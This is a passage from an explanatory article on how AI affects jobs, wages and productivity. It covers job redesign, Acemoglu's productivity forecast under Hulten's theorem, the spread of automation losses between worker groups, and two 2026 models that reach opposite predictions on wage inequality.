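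The machine alone would cut the cost from $73 to $63. Moving the boundary saves only another 60 cents, because the cost curve is almost flat near its lowest point. In this example, moving the boundary a distance d to its best position saves 60d² dollars, so if the best position is half as far away, the move saves only a quarter as much. In Gans's terms, smooth technological change has a first-order effect on what people do but only a second-order effect on costs through the redrawing of jobs. A substantial change in jobs might therefore not show up in productivity data. A firm might also leave the boundary where it is if reorganising has even a modest cost.

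Larger changes happen when the number of jobs changes. In the third row, the machine does most of the junior's work. Keeping a junior for the rest would cost $50.60 per unit, so the firm gives the leftover tasks to the senior and saves the cost of passing on work. The junior job disappears. The senior now works 0.6 hours per unit instead of 0.5, so demand for senior hours rises by 20% if output stays the same. Gans likewise finds that bundling can protect a top job while eliminating the less expert job that used to include the automated task. The example ignores training, but if people become seniors by first working as juniors, losing the junior job would eventually cause a shortage of seniors.

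The last row involves no automation. AI that summarises earlier work for the next person makes it cheaper to split work between people, so the firm creates three jobs instead of two. Dessein and Santos (2003), in *The Demand for Coordination*, found similar jumps in organisations, from rigid, specialised jobs to flexible jobs with many tasks.

Automation can also lead a firm to split a job if the machine's output has a standard form that anyone can work from. Suppose passing on work costs $16, so one person does every task, and a machine then takes over the tasks between 0.5 and 0.6. If the next person needs the full history of the case, splitting the job costs $73 per unit and keeping it whole costs $72. If the machine's standard output makes that history unnecessary, splitting costs only $57, and the tasks before the automated ones become a separate job that pays $50 an hour.

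### Two ways to redraw a radiologist's job

In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans imagines a hospital where a radiologist reads images and consults with physicians, while a technical employee handles quality assurance and governance of the hospital's AI models. If AI starts to read the images, the hospital could combine consultation and governance in one broad role or have a specialist for each. According to Markus' Academy, radiology is one of the best-paid specialties and hiring is at a record high, although the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton warned in 2016 that AI would displace radiologists.

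Suppose the old role and the broad role each split the day equally between two tasks, and pay depends on skill as in Freund and Mann's model. Skills and pay are in log points relative to a radiologist with a skill of zero in every task, so 0.2 means about 22% more.

| Radiologist | Reading | Consultation | Governance | Pay in old role | Pay in broad role | Pay in better specialist role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
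| A | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| C | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Reading skill loses its value under both redesigns. Governance skill had no value in the old role, but it accounts for half of pay in the broad role and all of pay in one of the specialist roles. B is excellent at consultation and poor at governance, so B gains 0.2 if the hospital splits the work into specialist roles and loses 0.2 if it combines the work into the broad role. C is fairly good at both and gains 0.1 either way.

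Specialist roles make better use of these three radiologists' skills, raising the average contribution of skill by about 0.13 log points over the broad role. The hospital would still choose the broad role if coordination between the specialists cost more than that gain.

### When studies hold occupations fixed

A researcher who values B's skills by the old role's mix of tasks would predict a pay advantage of 0.2, which is too low if the hospital creates specialist roles and too high if it creates a broad one. Gans describes the same pattern, in which estimates that assume fixed job boundaries may understate the value of being especially good at one task when firms split jobs and can overstate it when they merge them.

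Allowing the mix of tasks to change solves only part of the problem. In Freund and Mann's projection, the remaining tasks of an occupation expand to fill the day. Without reading, B would consult full-time and have a pay advantage of 0.4. That figure is right for the specialist role but far too high for the broad one, which includes governance, because the projection doesn't allow tasks to move in from another job.

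The problem also affects regressions of pay on exposure. If firms redraw exposed jobs more than others, the estimated effect of exposure is

effect in unchanged jobs + covariance(exposure, effect of redrawing) / variance(exposure)

Suppose half of all occupations are fully exposed, the rest are not exposed, and exposure lowers pay by 10% in jobs that firms leave unchanged. If firms split all the exposed jobs and specialists gain 15%, the regression estimate is about +5%. If firms merge them and workers lose another 8% because they have to do tasks that suit them less, the estimate is about −18%. In the May 2026 version of the bundling paper, Gans concludes that a regression with fixed job boundaries can get the sign wrong, and that the direction of the bias depends on how firms redraw jobs.

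The +5% correctly describes the change in pay in exposed occupations, including the effect of the redesign. But it would be a mistake to treat it as the effect of automation on an unchanged job, or to expect the same result where firms merge jobs instead of splitting them.

### Are employers redrawing jobs?

Firms have clearly redrawn the boundaries of jobs over several decades. Atalay and colleagues studied newspaper job advertisements from 1950 to 2000 and found that a substantial share of the change in American work took place within job titles. Vestrelli and Fronzetti Colladon (2026), in *Occupational Uniqueness and Wage Growth*, compared the tasks of 302 occupations in 1977 and 2018. Occupations had come to share more of their tasks, and wages grew more slowly in those that became less distinctive. Wages also grew more slowly where an occupation gained tasks that many other occupations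 already included, and faster where it lost such tasks. This is consistent with the idea that pay falls when more people can do a job.

Some of the increase in shared tasks may come from differences between the sources. The 1977 dictionary provided 114,873 task entries and O\*NET only 20,024. A broad description such as counting or weighing items fits more occupations than counting bananas does. Vestrelli and Fronzetti Colladon matched statements by meaning to reduce this problem, but it is hard to remove completely.

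Evidence from the generative AI period is more ambiguous. Chin and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, analysed postings on Upwork through 2025. AI-related postings included 3.35 tasks on average, compared with 3.19 in other postings. In AI-related postings, 8.4% of task pairs had been uncommon before generative AI, compared with 2.4% in other postings. Fixed-price budgets were 52% higher for AI-related work than for other work in the same category and month. Posted hourly rates were only 1.5% higher, but freelancers on hourly contracts worked 41% more hours in the first 90 days. Clients seem to be buying larger projects at about the same hourly rate.

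These differences don't show that any existing job became broader. A posting for building an AI application will contain unusual pairs of tasks because few clients wanted such applications before. When the researchers counted only pairs that had appeared in at least 20 earlier postings, AI-related postings still combined tasks in less common ways. But AI-related and other postings involved different tasks, and a freelance project is not a permanent job. The researchers also cite an OpenAI report on work-related ChatGPT messages that matched the tasks of a particular occupation. In 43.5% of these messages, that occupation was not the user's own. This suggests that people are doing tasks from other occupations, but without a figure from before ChatGPT, we can't tell whether they do so more than they used to.

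Chinese job advertisements show little redrawing of jobs within occupations. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title*, extracted tasks from 752.6 million advertisements posted between January 2022 and June 2026. Occupations made up mostly of tasks exposed to language models lost a larger share of postings, but the occupations that remained did not systematically lose their exposed tasks. From late 2023 to April 2026, the average exposure of advertised tasks fell by 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it rose by 0.012 with the mix of occupations held constant.

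If employers were separating exposed tasks from weakly bundled jobs, the remaining jobs should have become less exposed. The Chinese pattern looks more like whole jobs disappearing, as when a machine does most of a junior's work and the firm gives the rest to a senior. Chen and colleagues note that an ordinary downturn could also explain it. Advertisements may also miss changes in jobs, because employers may reuse old ones after the work has changed, and average exposure stays the same when one task replaces another that is equally exposed. Ahn and Carollo find that exposed American workers have switched activities more since language models appeared, but this finding concerns people already in their jobs, whose tasks can change without any new advertisement.

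A single job title can also cover very different work. In Chinese advertisements for the lowest-paid accounting jobs, core bookkeeping makes up 68% of the tasks mentioned. In those for the highest-paid jobs, it makes up 49%, and compliance and data analysis make up a larger share. If employers stopped hiring the lowest-paid accountants, the average accountant would seem to do less bookkeeping even if nobody's job had changed.

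Employers' accounts suggest that firms are merging jobs. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reported in 2026 that human resource executives see the effects of AI more in the consolidation of roles and in decisions not to hire. If a firm leaves a junior post empty and a senior colleague takes over its remaining tasks, vacancy data show only that the firm didn't advertise the post. To observe the merger, researchers would need to know which tasks the senior colleague did before and after it.

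## How do effects in single occupations add up across the economy?

If AI lets accountants handle 25% more accounts an hour, one accounting firm may hire more people while the profession as a whole shrinks. Customers who pay less for accounting may spend the difference at restaurants. Economists therefore have to work out where customers spend the money they save and where displaced workers look for work, not just add up estimates for single occupations.

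### How much more do customers buy?

Suppose output per hour rises by a factor g while the hourly wage stays the same. If labour is the only cost and competition passes the whole saving on to customers, the price falls to 1/g of its old level. With a price elasticity of demand η, customers buy g^η times as much, and producing that amount takes

g^η / g = g^(η−1)

times the original hours. With g = 1.25, hours fall by about 11% if η is 0.5 and rise by 25% if η is 2. At an elasticity of one, they don't change.

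The formula overstates hours of work at firms with large costs other than wages. If wages make up half of an accounting firm's costs, a 25% rise in output per hour lowers the price by 10% rather than 20%. Hours then fall by about 1% even if the elasticity of demand is 2, and they rise only if it is above roughly 2.1.

The elasticity also depends on whether one firm or a whole industry becomes more productive. Customers who would hardly buy more accounting at a lower price may still switch quickly to a cheaper accountant. Suppose the elasticity is 5 for a single firm and 0.5 for accounting as a whole. If only one firm makes the 25% gain, its hours rise to 2.4 times their old level, largely because it takes customers from competitors. If every firm makes the same gain, hours in the industry fall by 11%. Hampole and colleagues found faster job growth at firms that use more AI, but this is compatible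 with job losses if every firm adopts it.

Reinhard (2023), in *Essays on Productivity Dynamics and Labour Market Outcomes*, found part of this pattern in data from several OECD countries. Firms that became more productive hired more people, but the firms they overtook shrank or closed, which offset some of the job gains within the industry. On average, productivity growth did not reduce employment in the industry where it occurred, and it may have raised employment in industries that bought the cheaper products. These results cover all kinds of productivity growth, so they are only indirect evidence about automation. In a separate model of automation, Reinhard shows that a lower product price reduces demand for workers at firms in the same market that have not automated.

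The effect on total employment depends on the hours gained in other industries as well as the hours lost in one. In a simple example, an economy has 100 workers on equal pay, 10 of them accountants, and all spending ends up as wages. With g = 1.25 and η = 0.5, firms need only 8.9 accountants. Customers spend 10.6% less on accounting, and the money they save pays for 1.1 workers elsewhere. With η = 2, accounting gains 2.5 workers and other industries lose 2.5. Total employment stays at 100 in both cases, and everyone can buy more because accounting is cheaper.

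Real economies adjust less smoothly. An accountant may not be able to do the jobs that the extra spending creates, and some of the saving may go to the software's owners. But the example shows why we can't predict mass unemployment just by listing industries with inelastic demand.

### The adding-up rule and Acemoglu's forecast

In the example, accounting made up 10% of spending and became 20% cheaper, so the economy gained about 2%. This multiplication is a simple case of Hulten's theorem, which holds that a small improvement raises total output by the cost saving times the share of the economy where it occurs. The calculation does not require the elasticities. The gain is in total factor productivity (TFP), the amount an economy produces from a given quantity of labour and capital.

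Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied the theorem to AI. The forecast dates from 2024 and covers ten years. It starts from the finding that about 20% of the work in the US economy, measured by wages, is exposed to AI. Acemoglu assumed that firms could profitably automate 23% of this, which leaves 4.6% of tasks. Experiments with early AI tools suggested average labour savings of 27%. Since labour is only a little over half of the cost of a task, total costs fall by about 14.4%. The result is

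0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066

or 0.66% over the whole decade, less than 0.07% a year. Acemoglu then lowered the estimate to about 0.53%, on the grounds that the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. In June 2026, Lichtenberg (2026) still reported Acemoglu's estimate as roughly 0.55%, with about 5% of tasks automated and a gain in GDP of 1% to 1.5%. GDP grows by more than TFP because firms also invest in new equipment.

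Estimates differ mainly because of their inputs, not the formula. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares Acemoglu's paper with one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who used the same formula with different inputs. Their middle estimate was about 0.68 percentage points a year, ten times Acemoglu's. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) also multiplies a share of activity by a cost saving, but counts a wider range of occupations. It projects that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035.

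### Do the 2024 inputs still hold?

Estimates of how much labour AI saves on exposed tasks have risen sharply. According to *AI Economics* (2026), Acemoglu's evidence implied that workers with AI completed tasks 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast. Anthropic estimated from conversations with Claude in late 2025 that workers completed tasks with a similar share of the wage bill 9 to 12 times as fast. A ninefold speedup saves 89% of the labour. The table shows the results of using this figure in Acemoglu's formula, with and without the assumption that only 23% of exposed work is worth automating.

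| Share of tasks automated | Labour saved in those tasks | Gain in TFP over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 27% | 0.7% |
| 4.6% | 89% | 2.2% |
| 20% | 27% | 2.9% |
| 20% | 89% | 9.5% |

The last row is equivalent to about 0.9 percentage points a year. *AI Economics* reports that adjusting for failed tasks and bottlenecks lowers Anthropic's figure of 1.8 points to between 0.7 and 1.2.

The 89% is almost certainly too high for exposed work in general, because people bring Claude the tasks it is good at, and the conversations don't include time spent later correcting the results. The 23% is probably too low by now, because it comes from a study of computer vision, where a firm often had to build a system for each task. One language model can do many tasks at little extra cost. The second and third rows, which update only one input each, are three to four times Acemoglu's estimate.

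AI can save firms money only on tasks where they use it. According to The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, 41% of American workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, up from 31% a year earlier, but only about 13% of working-age adults used it every day. If the 41% used it for a ninth of their work, that would already match Acemoglu's 4.6% of tasks, though the survey does not show how much money their employers saved.

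Economists disagree about whether AI's productivity gains show up in national statistics yet. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They judge its effect on aggregate productivity to be small so far and attribute the recent pickup to factors that predate generative AI. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, reached the opposite conclusion in March 2026, after a large upward revision of the data. The question is hard to settle partly because the two usual measures of productivity have grown at different rates. Fortune (2026) reported in May that output per hour had grown solidly while TFP growth had been weak. Acemoglu's forecast concerns TFP, so fast growth in output per hour does not refute it. The gain he forecasts, 0.07% a year, is also far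 too small to detect in such noisy data, so economists could rule out the high forecasts long before they could confirm his.

### Why the rule fails for large changes

Hulten's theorem uses a task's share of spending before the task becomes cheaper. That share changes as the price falls, and whether it rises or falls depends on how easily firms and customers substitute between tasks. The constant-elasticity formula for a single job also works for a whole economy, with σ (sigma) as the economy-wide elasticity of substitution between tasks.

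Suppose 5% of costs are in tasks that become 27% cheaper. The simple rule gives a gain of 1.35%, and the exact formula gives between 1.4% and 1.8% for elasticities (σ) from 0 to 2. If the same tasks become 90% cheaper, the simple rule gives 4.5%, while the exact gain is 4.7% at σ = 0, 7.2% at 0.5, 12% at 1 and 45% at 2. The simple rule is therefore a reasonable approximation for the savings Acemoglu expected in 2024 but a poor one for ninefold speedups.

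Acemoglu's estimate covers only the effects of AI that come through cost savings in tasks. It leaves out new products, faster scientific research, and losses from harmful uses. Hulten's theorem also assumes that markets are efficient. If AI shifts customers between firms with high and low profit margins, total output changes for reasons unrelated to task costs.

### How losses spread between groups of workers

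The same aggregate gain could be shared equally among workers or leave some of them much worse off. *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, 2022) develops a way to calculate how the gain is distributed. It divides American workers into 500 groups by education, gender, age, race and whether they were born in the United States, and studies how each group's average wage changed between 1980 and 2016.

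They first estimated what share of its tasks each group had lost to machines. For each industry, they multiplied three numbers:

- the share of the group's wages that came from the industry
- how specialised the group was in routine jobs there, compared with the industry's average worker
- the percentage fall in labour's share of the industry's income that they attributed to automation.

Acemoglu and Restrepo then added up each group's task losses across industries. Suppose a group earns 40% of its wages in car making and the rest in schools, where nothing was automated. Within car making, the group is 1.5 times as specialised in routine jobs as other workers. If automation reduced labour's share in car making by 20%, the group lost 0.4 × 1.5 × 20% = 12% of its tasks. The method assumes that machines took over only routine tasks, and at the same rate for everyone doing them in an industry.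 Labour's share can also fall because firms gain market power or move work abroad, so they tested a version that used only the part of the fall that could be predicted from robots, specialised machinery and software.

If displaced workers could not compete for other groups' tasks, the change in a group's log real wage would be

(growth of output − share of tasks lost) / σ

when hours stay the same. Displaced workers do compete, however, which lowers other groups' wages too. Acemoglu and Restrepo describe these ripple effects with a propagation matrix, a table of numbers showing how much of a shock to each group ends up in the wage of every other group. The numbers are largest for groups that compete for many of the same tasks.

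In an example economy, groups A and B each earn half of all income, and machines take over 10% of A's tasks. At σ = 0.5, this lowers A's wage by 20 percentage points relative to B's if none of the effect spreads to B. Machines do the automated tasks 30% more cheaply, so by Hulten's theorem the economy gains 1.5%. If the price of machines does not change, workers as a whole receive the entire gain.

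| Situation | Real wage of A | Real wage of B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ripple effects | −8.5% | +11.5% | +1.5% |
| A quarter of each group's shock passes to the other | −3.5% | +6.5% | +1.5% |
| Same ripple effects, but machines save 80% | −1% | +9% | +4% |

Ripple effects halve the wage gap between the groups by shifting part of A's loss to B. Larger cost savings raise both groups' wages by the same amount, so they don't change the gap. A machine that saves little can therefore cause as much inequality as one that saves a lot, while leaving smaller gains to compensate the people it displaces.

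Acemoglu and Restrepo found that task losses accounted for between 50% and 70% of the changes in the US wage structure in simple regressions. These regressions compare groups with one another, so they cannot show what happened to real wages, and they do not model ripple effects. When they calculated the full general equilibrium, in which wages, prices and the assignment of tasks all adjust to one another, automation explained about half of the changes and raised productivity only modestly. The two results are not directly comparable, because a regression uses the coefficient that best fits the wage data, while the full calculation builds up the wage changes from estimated elasticities, ripple effects and cost savings. The full calculation has less freedom to fit the data, so it is reassuring that automation still explains so much of the changes.

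In their later review, Acemoglu and colleagues added a measure of new tasks, such as those created by computer-assisted design. When a group lost 10% of its tasks to automation, its wage fell by 12% relative to other groups and its hours per person fell by 8.2%. When a group gained 10% more new tasks, its relative wage rose by 8.5% and its hours rose by 26%. Automation and new tasks together accounted for 67% to 84% of wage changes between groups. This range is higher partly because it includes the effect of new tasks, so it does not mean that estimates of automation's effect have risen. Technologies that make skilled workers more productive in general, the standard explanation before the task approach, accounted for no more than a few percentage points.

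Pay and hours moved in the same direction for these demographic groups, whereas Autor and Thompson found that they moved in opposite directions when the expertise required by an occupation changed. Both findings can be true because people can enter an occupation whose work has become easier but cannot join a group defined by age and birthplace.

These percentages concern differences between the average wages of groups. They leave out inequality within each group, such as among women of the same age, education and background, some of whom may have gained from the technology that displaced others.

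### When workers bring all their skills to one job

Acemoglu and Restrepo's model assigns each task separately, so a displaced worker can take over any task they can now do most cheaply. Bundled jobs limit this, because workers must take all their skills to one employer.

Hernnäs (2020), in *Automation, Task Content and Occupations when Skills and Tasks are Bundled*, uses a model with two skills, routine and nonroutine. Each occupation pays a rate for each skill, and a worker earns that rate times the amount of the skill they have, summed over the two skills. As in Autor and Handel's model, the rates can differ between occupations.

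Suppose shops initially pay $20 per unit of nonroutine skill and $8 per unit of routine skill, while factories pay $12 and $18. A worker earns the same in both if the ratio of routine to nonroutine skill is

(20 − 12) / (18 − 8) = 0.8

and prefers the factory if the ratio is higher. Automation of routine work then changes pay to $21 and $7 in shops and to $13 and $14 in factories, which moves the dividing line to about 1.14. The figures are invented.

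| Nonroutine skill | Routine skill | Job and hourly pay before | Job and hourly pay after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Factory, $48 | Factory, $41 | −15% |
| 1 | 1 | Factory, $30 | Shop, $28 | −7% |
| 2 | 0.5 | Shop, $44 | Shop, $45.50 | +3% |

The worker in the second row limits the loss by moving to the shop, since staying in the factory would have meant $27. The worker in the first row stays in the factory because a shop would pay only $35, and so bears the full fall in what the factory pays for routine skill. If each skill had a single price across the economy, each worker would earn the same in a shop as in a factory, both before and after the fall. A researcher could then predict each worker's loss from skills alone.

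How a shock spreads also depends on whether each skill has a single price across occupations. If it does, a fall in the value of routine work in factories immediately lowers its value in shops. In Hernnäs's model, the shock spreads when workers who are nearly indifferent between occupations switch. They bring all their skills with them, so former operators who move to shops also add to the supply of nonroutine skill there, which can hold down pay for tasks that no machine can do. If few workers are close to switching, the shock mostly affects the occupation where it began, and the losses are larger but affect fewer people. Freund and Mann's estimates suggest that this matters for AI, since specialists in information processing have few good alternatives.

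Hernnäs finds that if tasks are complements, the reward for the automated skill falls and inequality rises in the occupation that uses this skill least. One likely reason inequality rises there is that workers earn most of their pay from nonroutine skill, so when the price of that skill rises, existing differences in skill produce larger differences in pay. In Swedish data for 1985 to 2013, the variance of wages increased in occupations with little routine work, and much of it was between people in the same narrowly defined occupation.

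The evidence is tentative, because Hernnäs published the paper as a preliminary draft before solving the model analytically or calibrating it. Men's scores for both cognitive and psychological skills in Swedish military tests predicted pay more strongly in less routine occupations. No occupation in the model can pay more for every skill, so this finding fits the model only if routine occupations pay more for something the tests did not measure, such as manual skill.

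### The elasticity in a job and the elasticity in the economy

The elasticity between tasks within a job, ρ, can differ from the elasticity between tasks across the economy, σ. For a lawyer's review and strategy, ρ is probably low. But if review becomes cheap, clients may bring more cases or use lawyers where they used to rely on insurance. The economy would then use much more review relative to other work.

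A standard result on the demand for inputs shows how large the difference can be. If a task makes up a share s of an industry's costs, a 1% fall in the price of the task raises the industry's use of it by approximately

(1 − s)ρ + sη

percent, where η is again the price elasticity of demand for the product. Suppose review is 40% of the cost of a case, and lawyers must combine it with other tasks in fixed proportions, so ρ is zero. If η is 3, a 1% fall in the price of review increases its use by 1.2%, and total spending on review rises, as it would if the tasks were substitutes. If η is 0.5, its use increases by only 0.2%. An economist who sees only national data on spending could get the sign of the relationship within the job wrong.

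Wage regressions alone cannot separate the value of σ from the size of ripple effects. If relative wages fall by 12% for every 10% of tasks lost, then σ is 10/12, or about 0.83, in an economy without ripple effects. But the same fall is also consistent with σ = 0.5 if ripple effects remove two fifths of the direct loss.

The value of σ can decide whether wages grow at all in the long run. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model an economy in which machines learn from data, and every unit of a task that anyone produces adds to the data for that task. A machine's productivity in a task is proportional to

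D^κ

where D is the amount of data and κ (kappa) is between zero and one. At κ = 0.2, doubling the data makes the machine 15% more productive. Firms give each task to whichever is cheaper, a worker or a machine.

When data on one task is useless for any other, the outcome depends on whether σ is above or below 1/κ, which is 5 in this example.

| Economy-wide elasticity | Where machines go | Tasks in the long run | Wages in the long run |
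|---|---|---|---|
| σ at or below 1/κ | Spread across tasks | Machines do almost all | Rise at first, then level off |
| σ above 1/κ, and tasks differ enough in how much machines learn from data | Concentrate where data is plentiful | People keep a fixed range | Grow without limit |

If tasks are complements, the economy cannot do without the ones that machines do badly, so people keep doing them and generate the data from which machines learn to replace them. If tasks are very close substitutes, firms use machines only for tasks where data is already plentiful. Machines never learn the other tasks well enough to be worth using, and the people who do those tasks benefit from growth in the rest of the economy.

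This reverses the usual conclusion about complements. Farboodi and colleagues note that with technology held fixed, stronger complementarity raises wages because human tasks become bottlenecks. In Korinek and Suh's model, workers are safe as long as some tasks are too complex for machines. Here, machines improve without limit as data accumulates, so no task stays out of reach. Because κ is below one, 1/κ is always above one, so wages always level off at the values of 0.5 to 0.67 that economists commonly use for the whole economy. A lawyer whose own tasks are strong complements may still do well for decades in such an economy.

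Automating the remaining tasks could take a very long time. The share of tasks left to people eventually shrinks in proportion to time raised to the power −κ/(1−κ). If the number of machines is fixed and κ = 0.2, halving that share takes about 16 times as long as the process has already lasted. If firms can accumulate machines, Farboodi and colleagues find that output grows explosively but wages still level off.

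Farboodi and colleagues prove that if data on each task improves machines at every other task, even indirectly through a long series of intermediate tasks, machines end up doing almost everything and wages level off, whatever the elasticity σ. Language models do transfer some abilities between tasks. A single model can answer questions on computer security and on business ethics, though training it to write emails will not teach it to drive. Computer scientists still dispute how far such transfer extends. Farboodi and colleagues' economic model treats all workers as identical and the list of tasks as fixed, so it cannot show in which occupations wages would level off first, or whether new tasks of the kind that raised wages after 1980 would keep them growing.

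## Why do models of the same technology predict different changes in wage inequality?

Two models published in 2026 start from similar estimates of the share of tasks that generative AI can automate but give opposite predictions for wage inequality. Althoff and Reichardt count 22% of tasks as automatable and predict that the 90/10 ratio (the wage at the 90th percentile divided by the wage at the 10th) will fall by 24%. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, count 21% of tasks as automatable, but their results imply that the ratio will rise by 9%.

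### When tasks become easier

In most models of automation, machines either take over a task or make workers faster at it. Althoff and Reichardt add a third effect, simplification, in which machines lower the skill a task requires. For example, a drafting tool might let a paralegal write a contract that used to need a lawyer.

Workers in their model have five skills (manual, mathematical, social, technical and verbal), and each task requires a certain level of each skill. Levels run from 1 to 7, as in O\*NET. Higher skills make a worker more productive in every task, but a worker who falls short of a task's requirements also pays a penalty. If d₁ to d₅ are the shortfalls in the five skills, the worker's output in the task is multiplied by

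exp(−0.044 × (d₁² + … + d₅²))

Simplification helps the least qualified workers most because the shortfalls are squared. The table shows the effect of lowering the requirement for one skill by one level.

| Worker's shortfall before | Output before, relative to a qualified worker | Output after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 level | 96% | 100% | 4% |
| 2 levels | 84% | 96% | 14% |
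| 3 levels | 67% | 84% | 25% |

Fully qualified workers gain nothing directly, and they face more competition.

Althoff and Reichardt use the same survey of young Americans as Freund and Mann, but they measure skills from tests and questionnaires that participants completed when young, such as vocabulary and reading tests for verbal skill. They then use each person's job history to infer how those skills developed. In their model, workers learn from tasks that are somewhat too hard for them, but little from tasks that are far too hard. Each year, workers choose among 93 occupations, considering what a job would teach them as well as what it pays. Changing occupation is equivalent to losing 29% of a year's wage.

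To find out what each task requires, the researchers had language models rate 19,530 O\*NET tasks on 35 skills. Averaged over occupations, the ratings agree well with O\*NET's own, with correlations of 0.79 to 0.93. The evidence for individual tasks is more limited and comes from economists' tasks, where the models' ratings had a correlation of 0.70 with the average of two human experts' ratings.

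The language models also estimated how AI would change these requirements, and most often predicted a fall of one level. In the main set of ratings, no task's average requirement rises. The economic model allows for tasks becoming harder, but with these ratings it can hardly reproduce results like those of the Kenyan experiment, in which AI widened the gap between strong and weak performers.

Job advertisements provide some support for the ratings. After 2022, advertisements used less specialised vocabulary in occupations that the researchers expected AI to simplify more. By early 2026, the expertise score of the wording had fallen, in relative terms, by about 0.4 standard deviations for each additional standard deviation of predicted simplification. However, employers' vocabulary may also have changed because they now write advertisements with AI.

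### Why average wages rise by 28% or by 0.3%

The main forecast assumes moderate AI progress, in which AI can do almost any freelance software job that takes an experienced person five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere. Once the economy has fully adjusted, average wages are 28% higher than without AI. The 90/10 ratio falls by 24%, compared with 13% if progress is slow and 33% if it is rapid. The model starts from a ratio of 2.96, below the 4.01 in the survey data, so it leaves out some sources of inequality that AI might not reduce.

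Althoff and Reichardt also ran the model with each effect of AI on its own. Augmentation alone raises average wages by 22% and automation alone by 8%, but simplification alone lowers them by 3%. People learn less when their tasks are easier, and with all three effects, average verbal skill falls from 3.58 to 3.34. Without simplification, the other two effects together raise inequality slightly. The growth in average wages therefore comes from augmentation and automation, and the fall in inequality comes from simplification.

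Simplification reduces inequality within occupations because weaker workers catch up with their colleagues. It also reduces inequality between occupations because more people can enter well-paid ones. In architecture and engineering, for example, employment rises and average pay falls, partly because less-skilled workers enter. By contrast, AI can automate all 12 of telemarketers' tasks but simplifies them little, so employment in their broader occupational group falls sharply while its relative pay hardly changes.

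The forecast for average wages in Althoff and Reichardt's paper was 24% in the November 2025 version and 21% in the January 2026 abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI, labor markets, and wages* (2026). The prediction that simplification reduces inequality has not changed.

These forecasts assume that every worker uses AI and loses no output by adopting it. In another version of the model, adopting AI reduces a worker's output by 22% to 28%, and the slowest learners lose the most. To offset this loss, AI must raise the output of the fastest learners by at least 28% and that of the slowest by at least 39%. Since AI raises wages by only 28% on average without the loss, firms either don't adopt it or lose most of the gain, and average wages rise by only 0.3%.

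The 90/10 ratio still falls by 15%, because simplification helps some low-skilled workers enough to cover their higher costs. But average wages barely grow, so low earners' gains must come largely at the expense of people who earn more.

The 0.3% is probably too low as a long-run forecast. The researchers inferred the adoption costs from how many people used AI at work in 2024, assuming that AI already had the abilities in their slow scenario. These include unloading dishwashers in some homes and completing half of all freelance software jobs that take a person a day. AI in 2024 was not that capable, so some of the low use counted as evidence of adoption costs must have reflected the limits of the tools. The model also includes the cost every year, although firms should have to pay for much of the training and reorganisation only once. Althoff and Reichardt themselves expect adoption costs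 to fall over time.

### A simpler model with the opposite result

Hosseini and Lichtinger build on Autor and Thompson's model, but measure the expertise an occupation requires as the average number of months of training its tasks take. They had GPT-5.2 rate the expertise each task requires with and without an AI assistant. With the assistant, 79% of the tasks at the second-highest of five levels dropped to the level below.

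In their model, AI can also change a requirement by automating tasks. AI can automate about 30% of the tasks of both aerospace engineers and university teaching assistants. For teaching assistants, these tasks include some of the more expert work, such as grading, but for engineers they are mainly paperwork. The share of the workforce qualified to be a teaching assistant rises by almost 30 percentage points, while the share qualified to be an aerospace engineer hardly changes. Few people have close to the expertise that aerospace engineering requires, so even a large fall in the requirement would qualify few more.

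The table compares the two models' results. Hosseini and Lichtinger report gaps in log wages, converted here into 90/10 ratios of average wages across occupations.

| Model | Effects of AI included | Change in 90/10 ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Althoff and Reichardt | All three | −24% |
| Althoff and Reichardt | All three, with adoption costs | −15% |
| Althoff and Reichardt | Augmentation and automation only | Slight rise in inequality |
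| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Lower entry requirements only | −9% |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Higher productivity only | +22% |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Both | +9% |

Both models therefore imply that easier work reduces inequality and that higher productivity alone increases it. The effects differ in size between the models, partly because Hosseini and Lichtinger estimate larger time savings in occupations that require more expertise, whereas productivity gains in Althoff and Reichardt's model are spread fairly evenly across the wage distribution.

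### How strongly pay responds

Another likely reason is that the models assume different elasticities of substitution between the products of different occupations. Hosseini and Lichtinger set the elasticity at 5, and Althoff and Reichardt set it at 1.57. With an elasticity of 5, customers switch readily to whatever becomes cheaper, so workers in an occupation that becomes more productive keep most of the gain as higher pay. Many new workers can also enter the occupation without a large fall in its pay. The table shows the change in an occupation's relative wage, using the wage formula in Hosseini and Lichtinger's model.

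| Change in the occupation | Elasticity of 5 | Elasticity of 1.57 |
|---|---|---|
| Output per hour rises 10%, same number of workers | +7.9% | +3.5% |
| Number of workers rises 10%, same output per hour | −1.9% | −5.9% |

The lower elasticity halves the effect that widens inequality and triples the effect that narrows it.

Hosseini and Lichtinger also derive a condition for when AI increases the expertise premium, the percentage by which wages rise when an occupation requires 1% more training. The premium is currently about 0.31. With their estimates, it rises if

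(elasticity − 1) × 0.036 > 0.133

This holds only if the elasticity is above about 4.7, so their value of 5 is barely high enough. At 1.57, the premium would fall to about 0.24. The premium is only a partial measure of inequality because it leaves out how many people work in each occupation. But the calculation suggests that whether inequality between occupations rises or falls could depend on the elasticity.

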